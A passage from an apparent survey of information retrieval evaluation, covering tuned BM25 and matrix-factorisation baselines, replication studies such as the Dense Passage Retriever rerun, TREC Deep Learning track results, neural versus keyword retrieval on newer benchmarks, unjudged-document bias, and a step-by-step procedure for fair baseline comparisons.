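Trotman and colleagues tuned BM25 and eight rival formulas with the same automatic search on a 2009 collection of Wikipedia articles, then tested them on a later Wikipedia collection and on older TREC collections. Several of the rivals were small corrections to BM25, for example to stop it from penalising long documents too heavily. Six of the rivals had beaten BM25 in earlier experiments, and the other two had beaten one of those six. Once tuned, the formulas differed very little, and the researchers could not say which was best. Additions such as stemming and RM3-like feedback, which work with any of the formulas, did help.

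*On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) looks at MovieLens 10M, a recommender-system benchmark of ten million film ratings on which researchers had reported steady progress for five years. The usual baseline for predicting these ratings is matrix factorisation, which gives each user and each film a list of numbers. To predict a rating, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The measure is root mean square error (RMSE), roughly the typical size of a mistake in stars, so lower is better.

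| Method | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, as two earlier papers reported it | 0.8256 and 0.803 |
| Bayesian matrix factorisation, as reported | 0.8197 |
| Best of the newer methods (2017) | 0.7634 |
| Matrix factorisation, rerun | 0.7720 |
| Bayesian matrix factorisation, rerun | 0.7633 |
| Bayesian version with viewing dates and histories | 0.7485 |

The two scores in the first row differ by 0.023, although they come from essentially the same method. All the newer methods from 2013 to 2017 together had lowered the error by only 0.018. After the rerun, the Bayesian version of matrix factorisation, which averages over many plausible sets of numbers, went from one of the worst methods to a tie with the best. It moved clearly ahead when it was also given information that researchers had learned to use a decade earlier.

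For the ordinary version, Rendle and colleagues tried only eight combinations of settings, pairing four strengths of regularisation (a penalty that keeps the numbers small) with two learning rates. The Bayesian version needed almost no tuning. The gain came mostly from searching good ranges, which they took from earlier work on the same kind of data, and from using much longer lists of numbers, up to 512 per user or film.

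This suggests that searching over many settings doesn't guarantee a strong baseline. Rendle and colleagues point out that the earlier papers had followed good practice, with tuning, public data and significance tests. One had reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for the Bayesian method, but a better setup changed the method's score by 0.056. A significance test measures the variation within one setup and can't show that the setup is bad.

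They compare this with the Netflix Prize, a contest that ran until 2009 to improve the film service's predictions. There too, the first results for matrix factorisation were poor. But entrants could win by improving an old method, so they kept working on it, and its published error fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985, a drop about as large as a whole year's progress by the contest leaders. Researchers working on MovieLens had no such incentive, since few journals would publish a better score for an old method.

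A year later, Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, retested one of the best-known newer methods. Neural collaborative filtering replaces the simple multiplication of the two lists with a neural network that learns how to combine them. In theory, such a network can imitate any formula of this kind, so researchers expected it to do at least as well as multiplication. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues had already found that neural collaborative filtering lost to other simple methods.

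Rendle and colleagues first searched three learning rates and three numbers of negative examples (items the user had not chosen). They then tried three strengths of regularisation around the best of these, and finally refined the most promising values. They made every choice on data separate from the test set. In the test, each method ranked one item the user had chosen among 100 random ones. Matrix factorisation put the chosen item in the top ten for 72.9% of users on MovieLens and 89.0% on Pinterest, compared with 70.9% and 87.8% for the neural method. The neural method won only one comparison across all the list lengths they tried.

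To find out why the more flexible method lost, they also generated artificial data in which multiplying the lists was the correct rule, and trained a neural network to learn it. With lists of 128 numbers and 128,000 artificial users, the network's error was more than 0.02 higher than the correct rule's, a gap larger than a year's progress on the Netflix Prize. The network could have represented the rule but would have needed far more data to learn it.

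### When a stronger baseline changes the conclusion

A stronger baseline doesn't always change how the systems rank. *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2021) repeated a 2020 experiment on finding Wikipedia passages that answer a question. Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) uses BERT to turn each question and passage into a list of 768 numbers, then looks for the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. The original paper compared DPR with BM25 and with a hybrid that adds the DPR and BM25 scores.

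Ma and colleagues used the DPR team's released trained models but wrote the rest of the software themselves. The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least one of the first 20 passages contained the answer. The DPR scores are from the rerun and are within half a point of the originals.

| Question set | DPR | BM25, original | BM25, rerun | Hybrid, original | Hybrid, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
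| Natural Questions | 79.5 | 59.1 | 62.9 | 78.0 | 82.6 |
| TriviaQA | 78.9 | 66.9 | 76.4 | 79.9 | 82.6 |
| WebQuestions | 75.0 | 55.0 | 62.4 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| CuratedTREC | 88.8 | 70.9 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 90.1 |
| SQuAD | 52.0 | 68.8 | 71.1 | 66.2 | 75.1 |

In the rerun, BM25 scored nearly seven points higher on average than in the original paper. On TriviaQA, this cut DPR's lead from about 12 points to 2.5. DPR still won on the same four question sets, so the paper's main claim held. The original paper had found little benefit from adding BM25 to DPR, but in the rerun the hybrid beat both of its parts on all five sets, and all but one of these gains were significant.

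Ma and colleagues tuned only the weight of BM25 in the hybrid, trying values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05. They don't describe retuning BM25 itself, and they could not explain why it did better than in the DPR team's experiments, because that team had not released its BM25 code. A poor BM25 run had apparently hidden a useful result. Lin and colleagues presented the replication's scores when they covered DPR in their survey of neural ranking.

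In the hybrid, the strengths of BM25 and DPR added up because the two methods found different passages. On Natural Questions, the top 20 passages from each overlapped by only 6%, or about two in common.

For ranking based on ready-made numerical features, the strong baseline is the boosted decision tree, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of those before it. *Are Neural Rankers Still Outperformed by Gradient Boosted Decision Trees?* (Qin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores reported in recent neural papers with those of the best publicly available tree program. Most of the neural models were worse by a large margin. Qin and colleagues note that some neural papers had left this program out of their comparisons, so strengthening the baseline mostly meant choosing the right program.

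Qin and colleagues used the result to look for weaknesses in the neural models and proposed a new design to fix them. A later paper, *Pretrained Deep Models Outperform GBDTs in Learning-to-Rank Under Label Scarcity*, shows that neural models can beat the trees when a search service has plenty of unlabelled data and few labelled examples, because they can learn from the unlabelled data first. Which method does better therefore depends on the data as well as on the tuning.

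### Does a rerun favour the old method?

People who set out to show that an old method is underrated may tune it harder than anyone tuned its rivals. They also tend to be experts in that method. Rendle wrote the software that produced the MovieLens results, and Koren was on the team that won the Netflix Prize. A researcher without their experience might not have reached the same scores. People defending an old method may also use a poor copy of the new one, because they don't know its quirks or because its inventors never released the code.

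The studies above deal with the second problem in different ways. Ma and colleagues ran DPR's original trained models and got almost the same scores as its inventors. For their main comparison, Rendle, Krichene and colleagues used the neural scores published by the inventors, which were probably too high because the inventors had used the test data to choose when to stop training. The problem applies more to Yang and colleagues, who relied on another group's copies of the models.

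Comparing a retuned baseline with a newer method's published score can still be unfair, because the inventors may not have fully tuned their own method. Rendle, Zhang and Koren concede that the newer MovieLens methods might also improve with more careful tuning. Their rerun shows that five years of papers had given no good evidence that the newer methods were better. It doesn't show that the newer methods are worse, which would take an experiment where both sides get the same tuning effort.

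Trying the same number of settings for each method can tune some far more thoroughly than others. Lin's search of 760 combinations covers BM25's two parameters thoroughly, but the same number spread evenly over ten parameters would allow fewer than two values for each. A small budget therefore favours simple methods, and a complex method may overtake them as the budget grows. Reporting each method's best score after 10, 100 and 1,000 trials would be more informative than reporting it after one fixed number. Computing time is another possible measure of effort. In the 2019 experiment with neural rankers, DRMM trained in about a minute and the other models took a few hours each.

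Trotman and colleagues came closest to an equal comparison by tuning nine formulas with the same search procedure on the same collection. The comparison in the 2018 rerun of the SemEval contest was less equal because the larger model with the BiLSTM used some settings chosen for the small network.

Unequal tuning can also work against the new technique. The first diversification experiment used a single value of λ for 71 very different systems, and more careful tuning favoured the new technique over the older one.

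With language models, the budget also includes the computing needed for each answer. Five copies of a model discussing a question for two rounds produce at least ten responses, while a single copy told to reason step by step produces one. The five debate systems described earlier used more computing than the single copy but did not consistently beat it. A stricter test would let the single copy answer ten times and take a majority vote. This would probably be a stronger baseline than one response, since voting over repeated answers was part of the winning system in the 2026 SemEval contest on comparing stories.

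## Where complex rankers beat strong baselines

Many reported gains in search research shrank or vanished when researchers tuned the baseline. The main exception is ranking with pretrained language models, which began to beat well-tuned word-matching methods in 2019 and have stayed ahead on most tests since. Their lead ranges from almost nothing to several times the baseline's score, depending mostly on the training data and the kind of query.

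### Two ways to rank with a language model

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of general text, for example by filling in hidden words. To use one for ranking, researchers train it further on examples of relevant and irrelevant texts.

One method gives the model the query and a passage together. With BERT, the program joins the two into one text, with a marker at the start and another between them. The network has a dozen or more layers, and in each one it recalculates the numbers that represent a word as a weighted mix of the numbers for all the words in both texts. What it computes for "bank" in the passage can therefore depend on whether the query is about loans or rivers. A small classifier then takes the final list of numbers for the opening marker, *h*, and turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

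$$s(q,d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The weights *w* and *b* are trained along with the rest of the network. This design, called a cross-encoder, is slow because it runs the whole network again for every passage, so it usually only reranks a list of candidates.

Dense retrieval, the method behind the Dense Passage Retriever, represents the query and the passage as separate lists of numbers (vectors) and scores them by their dot product, the same multiply-and-add rule that matrix factorisation uses. A search service can compute the passage vectors in advance and then only has to process each new query, but the model must compress each passage into one vector before the query arrives.

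To train such a model, researchers show it a query with one relevant passage, *d*⁺, and several irrelevant ones, and adjust the network to reduce

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)}}{e^{s(q,d^+)}+\sum_{d^-}e^{s(q,d^-)}}$$

If the relevant passage scores 5 and two irrelevant ones score 4 and 2, the fraction is 0.71 and the loss is 0.35. Most of that loss comes from the passage that scored 4. Researchers therefore look for hard negatives, passages that seem relevant but aren't.

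Both methods can match a query to a passage that shares no words with it. A third approach, learned sparse retrieval, represents text as a weighted list of words, as BM25 does, but a neural network sets the weights and adds related words that the text doesn't contain. SPLADE is a well-known example.

### Lin's change of view

In December 2018, Lin complained that neural ranking papers were beating weak baselines. Three months later, *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval* (2019) reported a neural reranker that significantly improved on tuned BM25 with RM3, the strong baseline from Lin's essay. The method was simple. BERT scored a document's sentences one at a time, and the researchers combined the scores.

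The researchers got their best results by fine-tuning BERT on tweets labelled for relevance, even though the documents to be ranked included news articles. Fine-tuning on question-answering data worked less well. They concluded that training on the right task mattered more than training on the right kind of text. Yang and colleagues suspected that a shortage of labels had held back older neural models on Robust04. These results suggested a way round that shortage, since a pretrained model could learn about relevance from another collection.

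The researchers tested only one of their settings for significance, to guard against a lucky result. Their scores were the highest they knew of for neural methods on the two collections, but some older non-neural methods had scored higher.

In December 2019, Lin published *The neural hype, justified!* to "publicly recant my heretical beliefs", citing exciting progress in the preceding months. The recantation fits the original complaint quite well, since BERT had now beaten a good baseline.

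### TREC's Deep Learning track

The best evidence comes from a TREC contest that began in 2019. Entrants could train on MS MARCO, which has labels for hundreds of thousands of queries, far more than Robust04. The two tasks were ranking short passages and ranking whole documents. Teams marked each run as traditional (such as BM25 and RM3), neural without pretraining, or using a pretrained model at any stage. NIST assessors used a scale from 0 to 3 to judge results from all three kinds of system. This matters because scoring programs usually treat an unjudged text as irrelevant, so a collection judged only from the results of word-matching systems can penalise a neural system for finding relevant texts that those systems missed.

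The table compares the best pretrained run with the best traditional run on nDCG@10. The figures come from *Overview of the TREC 2021 Deep Learning Track* and *Overview of the TREC 2022 Deep Learning Track*, both by Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025).

| Year | Passages: neural gain | Passages: queries won | Documents: neural gain | Documents: queries won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 38% | 84% | 29% | 84% |
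| 2020 | 42% | 88% | 23% | 84% |
| 2021 | 36% | 89% | 15% | 72% |
| 2022 | 125% | 97% | 76% | 93% |

In 2021, the best neural run scored 0.749 on passages and the best traditional run scored 0.549. On documents, the scores were 0.744 and 0.647. In 2022, the best neural runs scored 0.718 on passages and 0.761 on documents, while the best traditional runs scored an estimated 0.32 and 0.43. Neural runs without pretraining fell from 27% of entries in 2019 to 10% in 2020, and nobody submitted one in 2021 or 2022.

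Neural methods had more chances to score well by luck, with 48 document runs in 2021 against 18 traditional ones. If all the runs were equally good and the scores of any two differed by about 0.15 from query to query, the extra runs would account for only about 0.006 of the neural methods' 0.097 lead.

The size of the neural lead still depended on the baseline. In 2021, plain BM25 scored 0.512 on documents and BM25 with RM3 scored 0.534. Splitting each document into segments raised the score of BM25 with RM3 to 0.619. The best neural run beat plain BM25 by 45%, but beat the best traditional run by only 15%. The latter may not have been purely traditional, because its team had also marked it as using dense retrieval.

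The 2022 gains probably overstate the advantage of neural systems. All 21 traditional runs that year were extra baselines requested by the organisers, not official entries, so few people, if any, were trying hard to win with a traditional method. This can't explain the whole increase from 2021, though, because the best neural passage run that year beat even a routine baseline, BM25 with RM3, by 67%, far less than the 125% in 2022.

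Craswell and colleagues suggest that harder queries contributed. In earlier years, the collection included Bing's top results for the test queries wherever possible, so it nearly always held several good answers. In 2022 the organisers chose queries whose Bing results they had not used to build the collection. NIST also discarded queries for which at least half of the first 100 judged passages were relevant. On the new queries, the best traditional passage score fell by 0.23 from the year before, while the best neural score fell by only 0.03.

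Rerankers also did worse on the harder queries. In 2022 the best run that searched the whole passage collection beat the best run that reranked the organisers' 100 candidates by 36%, compared with 6% the year before. The supplied candidates scored 0.18 on a measure of how much relevant material the top 100 contained, while the winner's own list scored 0.43.

Dense retrieval alone was also not enough to win. The best dense run without a second stage scored 10% below the passage winner in 2021 and 23% below in 2022. A team that used SPLADE followed by reranking, with no dense retrieval, won the 2022 document task and came within 0.004 of winning the passage task.

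### How far new judgments changed the order

MS MARCO's labels are sparse because they mark only the Bing results that someone used to write an answer. The TREC organisers scored the same runs twice, once with these labels and once with NIST's much fuller judgments. They compared the two resulting rankings of the runs using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no more agreement than chance and −1 for reversed rankings.

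| Year | Documents | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 2020 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 2021 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

A tau of 0.69 means the two sets of labels put about 85% of all pairs of systems in the same order, and a tau of 0.43 means they do so for just over 70%. The document run that did best on the MS MARCO labels in 2021 came 15th on the NIST labels.

Some systems had learned to favour documents from the old collection. In 2021 the organisers enlarged the collection from 3.2 million documents to about 12 million, of which 2.7 million were carried over. Only these old documents could have a positive MS MARCO label, so every positive training example was old. A random ranking would fill 22.5% of its top ten places with old documents, but in some runs the share was about 72%. These runs did very well on MS MARCO's labels and less well on NIST's. When Craswell and colleagues removed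 the new documents from the runs and the judgments, tau rose from 0.43 to 0.56.

BM25 doesn't learn from labels, so it can't pick up a bias like this. Part of a learned system's lead on the data it was trained for may come from such a bias. But the best neural runs here also won on NIST's judgments, where new documents count as much as old ones.

### Unfamiliar subjects and harder queries

BEIR, a 2021 benchmark, combined existing datasets on many subjects to test models on material they had not been trained on. BM25 did well there, and for some years people cited this as a reason to doubt that neural search would work outside its training data.

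BEIR may have favoured word matching. Killingback and Zamani (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* that the task in several BEIR datasets is to find a text written as the answer to a question. Such answers usually share more words with the question than documents in an ordinary search share with the query.

Later neural models also learned from much more varied data. Alibaba's GTE models, for instance, were trained on 800 million pairs of related texts from sources such as question-and-answer sites, computer code and social media. The table compares these newer models with BM25 on three recent benchmarks. Scores are averages over each benchmark's datasets, using nDCG@10 for the first two benchmarks and nDCG@20 for the third.

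| Benchmark | Datasets | BM25 | Best neural retriever | Best after reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUMB (2025) | 8 | 0.128 | 0.346 | – |
| BRIGHT, rerun in 2026 | 12 | 0.148 | 0.369 | 0.403 |
| CoverageBench (2026) | 7 | 0.431 | 0.650 | 0.676 |

Killingback and Zamani's benchmark, CRUMB, consists of searches that each have several requirements. Of the eight neural models tested on it, the 7-billion-parameter version of GTE performed best on average.

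| CRUMB task | BM25 | GTE 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Films that people half remember | 0.011 | 0.253 |
| Theorems that help with a maths problem | 0.021 | 0.374 |
| Code that solves a programming problem | 0.041 | 0.395 |
| Laws that answer a legal question | 0.064 | 0.428 |
| Web pages that help with a forum question | 0.088 | 0.327 |
| Films and other entities that meet logical conditions | 0.197 | 0.227 |
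| Clinical trials that suit a patient | 0.224 | 0.370 |
| Scientific papers that meet several criteria | 0.376 | 0.391 |

BM25 was close to useless on the first three tasks, where queries and documents share little vocabulary. In the code task, for example, the solutions often use short variable names and have few comments. On the logical queries, such as "German spy comedy films, or 2000s comedy-drama mystery films", BM25 beat five of the eight neural models. No model did well on these, and the highest score was 0.231.

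In BRIGHT, queries are long problem statements, and a relevant document may supply a missing idea without resembling the question. In *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark's baselines with public software. BGE, a general-purpose dense model, scored 13.8 out of 100, a point below their best version of BM25. Reason-Embed, a 4-billion-parameter model trained for queries that need reasoning, scored 36.9. On finding theorems for maths problems, it scored 45.5 and BM25 scored 4.9. But Reason-Embed also received a tailored instruction for each BRIGHT task, so some of its lead comes from preparation for this benchmark.

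The rerun also revealed a poorly documented detail in the original baseline. When a question contains a word eight times, ordinary BM25 counts the word's score eight times. The original BRIGHT experiments also applied BM25's formula to the query, so each repetition adds less than the one before. With the rerun's settings and a query as long as the average document, eight occurrences count only 1.7 times as much as one. This version scored 14.8 on BRIGHT, against 13.7 for ordinary BM25, but it did 0.8 points worse on average across 75 tasks from six benchmarks.

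Combining BM25 with BGE scored 17.7, better than either alone, but combining BM25 with Reason-Embed lowered the average from 36.9 to 35.9 or 31.1, depending on how the two were combined. Adding word matching to a dense retriever had helped in the replication of Dense Passage Retriever, but here it mostly helped when the two methods were about equally good.

*CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) measures how well search results cover the different facts needed to write a full report. BM25 averaged 0.431, and Qwen3-8B, a dense model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.650. The dense model won on six of the seven datasets, with its biggest lead on a multilingual one (0.819 to 0.328). BM25 won only on a dataset from a TREC contest on fair ranking (0.143 to 0.094). Samuel and colleagues think exact word matching had an advantage there because they had rewritten the queries to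 name the things a good list should include, such as different world regions.

The dense model's lead was smaller on coverage. Its top 20 results contained 68% of the separate facts or subtopics on average, compared with 57% for BM25. BM25 missed many relevant documents but often found at least one for each subtopic.

None of these three comparisons tuned BM25's parameters, so their baselines were not strong. BRIGHT has no development data to tune on, but CRUMB does. A stronger baseline would probably not have changed the result, though. In TREC's 2021 passage task, the best traditional run beat plain BM25 by 23%. A gain of that size would raise BM25 to about 0.53 on CoverageBench and 0.16 on CRUMB, still well behind the best dense models.

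### When complexity paid

Varied and demanding training data made a large difference. Killingback and Zamani tested two dense models built on the same 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and trained on MS MARCO. One of them, Promptriever, also learned from added instructions and from hard negatives written to test whether it followed the instructions. It averaged 0.318 on CRUMB, compared with 0.179 for the other model. The two differed in other ways too, so the data may not account for the whole gap.

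Size alone helped less. Among models trained only on ordinary MS MARCO data, going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters raised the dense version's score from 0.174 to 0.179. The developers had fixed the computing budget, so the larger model made fewer passes through the data, and this comparison may understate the value of size. With GTE's much broader training data, going from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters raised the score from 0.266 to 0.346.

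Pretraining seems to have been just as important. The older neural models that Yang and colleagues tested did not use pretrained language models, and most of them failed to improve the kind of baseline that BERT beat.

Neural models also gained most where queries and relevant texts shared few words, as in the first rows of the CRUMB table. Their gains were larger on long queries too. In the 2021 TREC passage task, the best traditional run scored 0.60 on queries of fewer than ten words and 0.51 on longer ones, while query length made little difference to neural runs.

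SemEval's question-ranking contest met almost none of these conditions. It had little training data, it came before BERT, and its candidates tended to share words with the question, so it is not surprising that a small network could perform about as well as the winners.

### Cost, speed and search by AI agents

A dense retriever has to encode the whole collection once before anyone can search it. A reranker processes only a few texts per query, but it has to process them again for each new query. In CoverageBench, the largest collection has 113.5 million passages, and the rerankers processed 50 candidates per query. If the two models are about the same size, reranking will have used as much compute as encoding that collection after about 2.3 million queries. For CRUMB's collection of 23,839 theorems, this happens after fewer than 500 queries.

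Storage adds to the cost. GTE 7B's vectors have 4,096 numbers each. At four bytes per number, storing vectors of that length for all 113.5 million passages would take about 1.9 terabytes, though a service could compress them. Switching to a better model also requires processing every passage again. BM25 avoids most of these costs, so a small gain in quality may not justify replacing it.

Reranking with a large language model also takes more computation per point gained when the first search is already good. In the BRIGHT rerun, the models received 20 candidates at a time and moved up the list ten places at each step, so covering 100 candidates took nine prompts per query. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b raised a weak first ranking from 17.5 to 33.4, but it raised Reason-Embed's only from 36.9 to 40.3. Even after reranking, the weak ranking scored lower than Reason-Embed's did without reranking.

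Adding a weaker reranker to a good system can lower its score. Reranking with Qwen3-8B, a general language model, lowered Reason-Embed's score from 36.9 to 35.7, and its score on LeetCode programming problems fell from 37.1 to 19.4. In CoverageBench, a reranker with 8 billion parameters lowered the dense model's average from 0.650 to 0.632.

AI agents change the comparison because they can search many times for one task. An agent whose first search fails can try a synonym or, like RM3, take new words from the first results. This addresses BM25's main weakness, which is missing relevant documents that use different words from the query, and each extra keyword search takes little compute.

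Tests in which a language model rewrites the query once suggest how much this might help. On BRIGHT's leaderboard, systems that use such rewriting score more than ten points higher than systems that use the original queries. In CRUMB, rewriting helped the weaker retrievers but made the strongest one worse on every measure. Agents that rephrase well should therefore narrow the gap between keyword and vector search. But a single rewrite is only a rough stand-in for an agent, which also reads the results and decides when to stop.

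Keyword search may also remain useful to agents that work with exact names, such as function names. On BRIGHT's questions about Pony, a little-used programming language, BM25 alone scored 7.9 and Reason-Embed 12.0, but merging their rankings gave 25.6. An agent with both tools could choose between them for each search. A fair test of the tools would compare how many tasks the agent completes with each one and how much compute it uses for all its searching and reading, since a search that takes little compute but returns poor results can leave the agent with more text to read.

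## How to compare a learned ranking system with a baseline fairly

Researchers have to make most of the decisions behind a fair comparison before they see any test scores. Each of these seven steps prevents a mistake that has already produced misleading results.

1. Choose two baselines, the strongest simple method available and the best published result on the same data. A weak baseline can make an ordinary system look like progress, as when a neural model's 19% gain vanished against a tuned BM25 with RM3. The software matters as well as the method. Lin points out that programs that all claim to run BM25 can score quite differently, because they split text into words, trim word endings and drop common words in different ways. A paper should therefore name the program and its version.
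2. Tune both systems on the same development data, try the same number of settings for each, and report that number. Otherwise the gain may come from the tuning alone. A very large search can also backfire. On one split of Robust04, Lin got a slightly lower score from tuning BM25 and RM3 together (29.6) than from tuning them one after the other (29.9), apparently because the larger search fitted quirks of the tuning queries.
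3. Add the new part to the strong system, and report scores with and without it. A gain over a weak system often shrinks on a strong one. If the final score mixes the new part with BM25, report the weights too. Lin notes that many neural rankers work only in such a mixture, often with most of the weight on BM25.
4. Name one primary run before seeing any test scores. The best of many runs looks better than it is through luck.
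5. Publish the score on every query, with a confidence interval for the average difference. An average can hide a lead that comes from a single query. Other researchers also need these scores to test the difference. Lin could not do so for the neural model because its rankings weren't available.
6. Train the system several times with different random seeds, and report the average and the spread. One lucky training run can account for a gain of nearly a point.
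7. Report the cost, including labelled examples, training time and computing per query. Without it, a reader can't judge whether a small gain is worth having.

### Extra steps for ranking

If the baseline is a commercial search engine, researchers should save its full list of results with the date, the exact query and any filters. Repeating the same queries a few months later would show how much the engine's ranking changes over time. Nobody knows how much Google's ranking changed between SemEval's two contests. The CLEF LongEval Lab, a contest at a European evaluation conference, similarly tests entrants' systems on data from several dates. Researchers should also run BM25 on the engine's candidates, since anyone can repeat that run later.

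A team whose system uses a search engine's rank as a feature should report scores for the engine's ranking alone, the system without that feature, and the system with it. Whether the system beats the engine can depend on that one feature, as it did for Da San Martino and colleagues' tree kernels.

A team that builds both a new first search and a new reranker should also test the reranker on candidates that other teams use. Otherwise nobody can tell which part produced the gain. For this reason, Craswell and colleagues gave every team in TREC's Deep Learning contest the same 100 candidates.

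Testing on several collections helps show whether a gain depends on one kind of query. The BM25 variant that beat ordinary BM25 on BRIGHT in tests by Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues was 1.6 points worse on BEIR (95% interval 0.7 to 2.5) and 2.2 points worse on MIRACL, a multilingual benchmark. Someone who had tested it only on BRIGHT could easily have recommended it for general use.

Researchers should choose the collections in advance, so that they can't drop the ones where their system does badly. Fröbe, Reimer and colleagues note in *The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform* (2023) that many studies report only some of BEIR's datasets, often without a clear reason. Software such as *SuiteEval* (2026) aims to reduce the effort of running them all by handling whole benchmark suites.

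### Documents that nobody judged

Even a careful comparison can be unfair if the test collection favours older systems. In collections such as TREC's, assessors usually judge only a pool of documents, which the organisers build by merging the top results (often the first 10 or 100) from many systems. Scoring programs usually treat unjudged documents as irrelevant.

Suppose assessors judged two documents, X and Y, relevant to a query, but never judged a third relevant document, Z, because no system in the pool found it. An old system ranks X first and Y second, and misses Z. A new system ranks Z first, X second and Y third. On the official judgments, the old system's average precision is 1 and the new one's is 0.58. If an assessor then judges Z, the old system drops to 0.67 and the new one rises to 1.

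Most test collections predate neural rankers, as *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) points out, so researchers worried that these collections would underrate neural systems. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin tested this in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022), using a TREC collection from 1999. The original pools held the top 100 documents from each of 71 runs, and assessors had judged 86,830 documents for 50 queries.

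One study pooled the top 50 documents from three new neural runs, two new runs based on BM25, and 52 old runs that had never contributed to a pool. Assessors judged the 3,842 documents that had not been judged before and found only 158 relevant. Ranking all 134 runs by MAP gave almost the same order with the old judgments as with the enlarged set (a Kendall's tau of 0.993). A BERT reranker moved from 52nd place to 51st.

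Two of the three neural runs scored below BM25, so a better neural system might have found more relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues think such a system is unlikely to change the result much, because it would have to rank many unknown relevant documents above the known ones on many queries. But the effect on a single query can be large. The BERT reranker rose 53 places on one query after the new judgments.

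The 1999 collection also had unusually good pools. In some of its runs, people adjusted the searches by hand, and these runs found 1,131 relevant documents that no other original run had found. The newly pooled runs found fewer than 100 of those documents. A collection with shallow pools from a few similar systems could miss far more relevant documents.

Missing relevance labels appear to be a greater concern in newer benchmarks. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) reports a search for missing labels in the results of 25 retrieval systems, in which language models debated whether each passage was relevant. On average, 17.1% of a system's top ten results were relevant but unlabelled. The share was higher for recent systems and for those that rerank results or rewrite queries.

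Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, estimated how much scores can change when documents found by only one family of systems are treated as irrelevant. They ran 11 systems from six families on four datasets, had GPT-4.1 judge the top 100 results of each, and then tested one family at a time. The largest penalty on each dataset ranged from 0.008 to 0.055 nDCG@10, with the highest on a collection of medical papers. Across the datasets, 19 pairs of systems swapped places. A penalty of 0.055 could hide a real improvement as large as those researchers often report.

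Researchers can check whether missing judgments put a new system at a disadvantage by counting the unjudged documents in each system's top ten. If the new system has many more than the baseline, someone should judge those documents without knowing which system returned them. Nelson and colleagues do this with a language model whenever they add a system, and they reuse all the earlier judgments. Because their 11 systems often returned the same documents, the model judged about 650,000 results instead of 1.9 million.

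The language model's judgments agreed with human judgments on which of two systems had the higher nDCG@10 for 78% to 91% of pairs. Agreement was lowest on the medical collection, where the human labels came from experts. A language model might also favour results from rankers built on similar models, so researchers should compare a sample of its judgments with human ones.

Organisers can prevent much of the problem by building better pools. For *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), a multilingual collection, assessors judged at least the top 20 documents of every run, so every document that counted towards an entrant's score on the official measure, nDCG@20, had been judged. In TREC's 2022 Deep Learning contest, 59 of the 142 runs were extra baselines that the organisers requested to make the pools more varied. The organisers also kept a query only if fewer than 40% of the passages judged for it were relevant,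 because a higher share suggests that many other relevant passages were missed.

Duplicate documents can cause the same kind of error. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that BRIGHT sometimes labels one copy of a text relevant but not another identical copy. Correcting this raised the strongest retriever's score by up to 1.4 points on a single task, but the two general-purpose retrievers gained at most 0.5.

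### The procedure on SemEval's question-ranking data

Crowd workers labelled all ten candidates for every question in subtask B, so unjudged documents can't distort the scores as long as systems only reorder those ten. If teams could search the whole forum, the organisers would need to pool the systems' top results for judging. Pooling the top ten from 11 teams and five baselines for 70 questions would give up to 11,200 pairs to judge, although overlap between the systems would reduce that number. The 2016 test set has 700 pairs.

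The organisers could have run several more baselines with little effort. In the table, the cosine scores come from Charlet and Damnati, and the BM25 and regression scores come from Kunneman and colleagues.

| Run | What beating it would show | MAP, 2016 | MAP, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's order | The forum's search would improve | 74.75 | 41.85 |
| BM25 | The system beats a formula anyone can rerun | 73.33 | 44.98 |
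| Cosine with cleaned and weighted words | The system beats careful word counting | 75.53 | 44.37 |
| Regression on three similarity scores | Elaborate features add to a few simple ones | 75.48 | 46.74 |
| KeLP's 2016 system, modified and retrained | Systems have improved since the last contest | – | 49.00 |

Fewer teams would have beaten the stronger baselines than beat Google's order. Only four teams in 2016 and six in 2017 scored above the weighted cosine, and none in 2017 beat KeLP's older design. These baselines have an advantage over the entries because researchers computed most of the baseline scores after the test labels were public. To make the comparison fair, organisers would have to choose the text cleaning and the weights beforehand, using the training and development questions.

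The organisers could also try combining one word-matching score with the reciprocal of Google's rank, using a single tuned weight. This would give teams that use Google's rank a simple baseline with the same information.

A team's report would start with its primary run and that run's average lead over each baseline. Suppose the run leads the weighted cosine by 3 points, and the differences on single questions have a standard deviation of 15 points. On the 70 questions of 2016, the 95% interval would run from −0.5 to 6.5 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The same lead on the 158 questions of both test sets combined would have an interval from 0.7 to 5.3 points.

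The team would also report how many questions it won, lost and tied. Any two systems tie on questions with no relevant candidate, so only 62 questions in 2016 and 59 in 2017 can show a difference between entries. The team would also give the score without Google's rank, the spread over about five training runs, the number of settings it tried for each system, and the time the system takes per question.

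A test with 70 questions would be too small to show reliably whether a trained system beats well-tuned word matching by a point or two. Under the same assumption about the standard deviation, reliably detecting a true gain of 2 points takes about 440 questions. The two contests together had 475 labelled questions, which is enough if researchers use cross-validation to test on all of them. The training questions have noisier labels and the test would no longer be blind, but this experiment might still be more informative than another contest with 70 new questions.

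### Software and platforms

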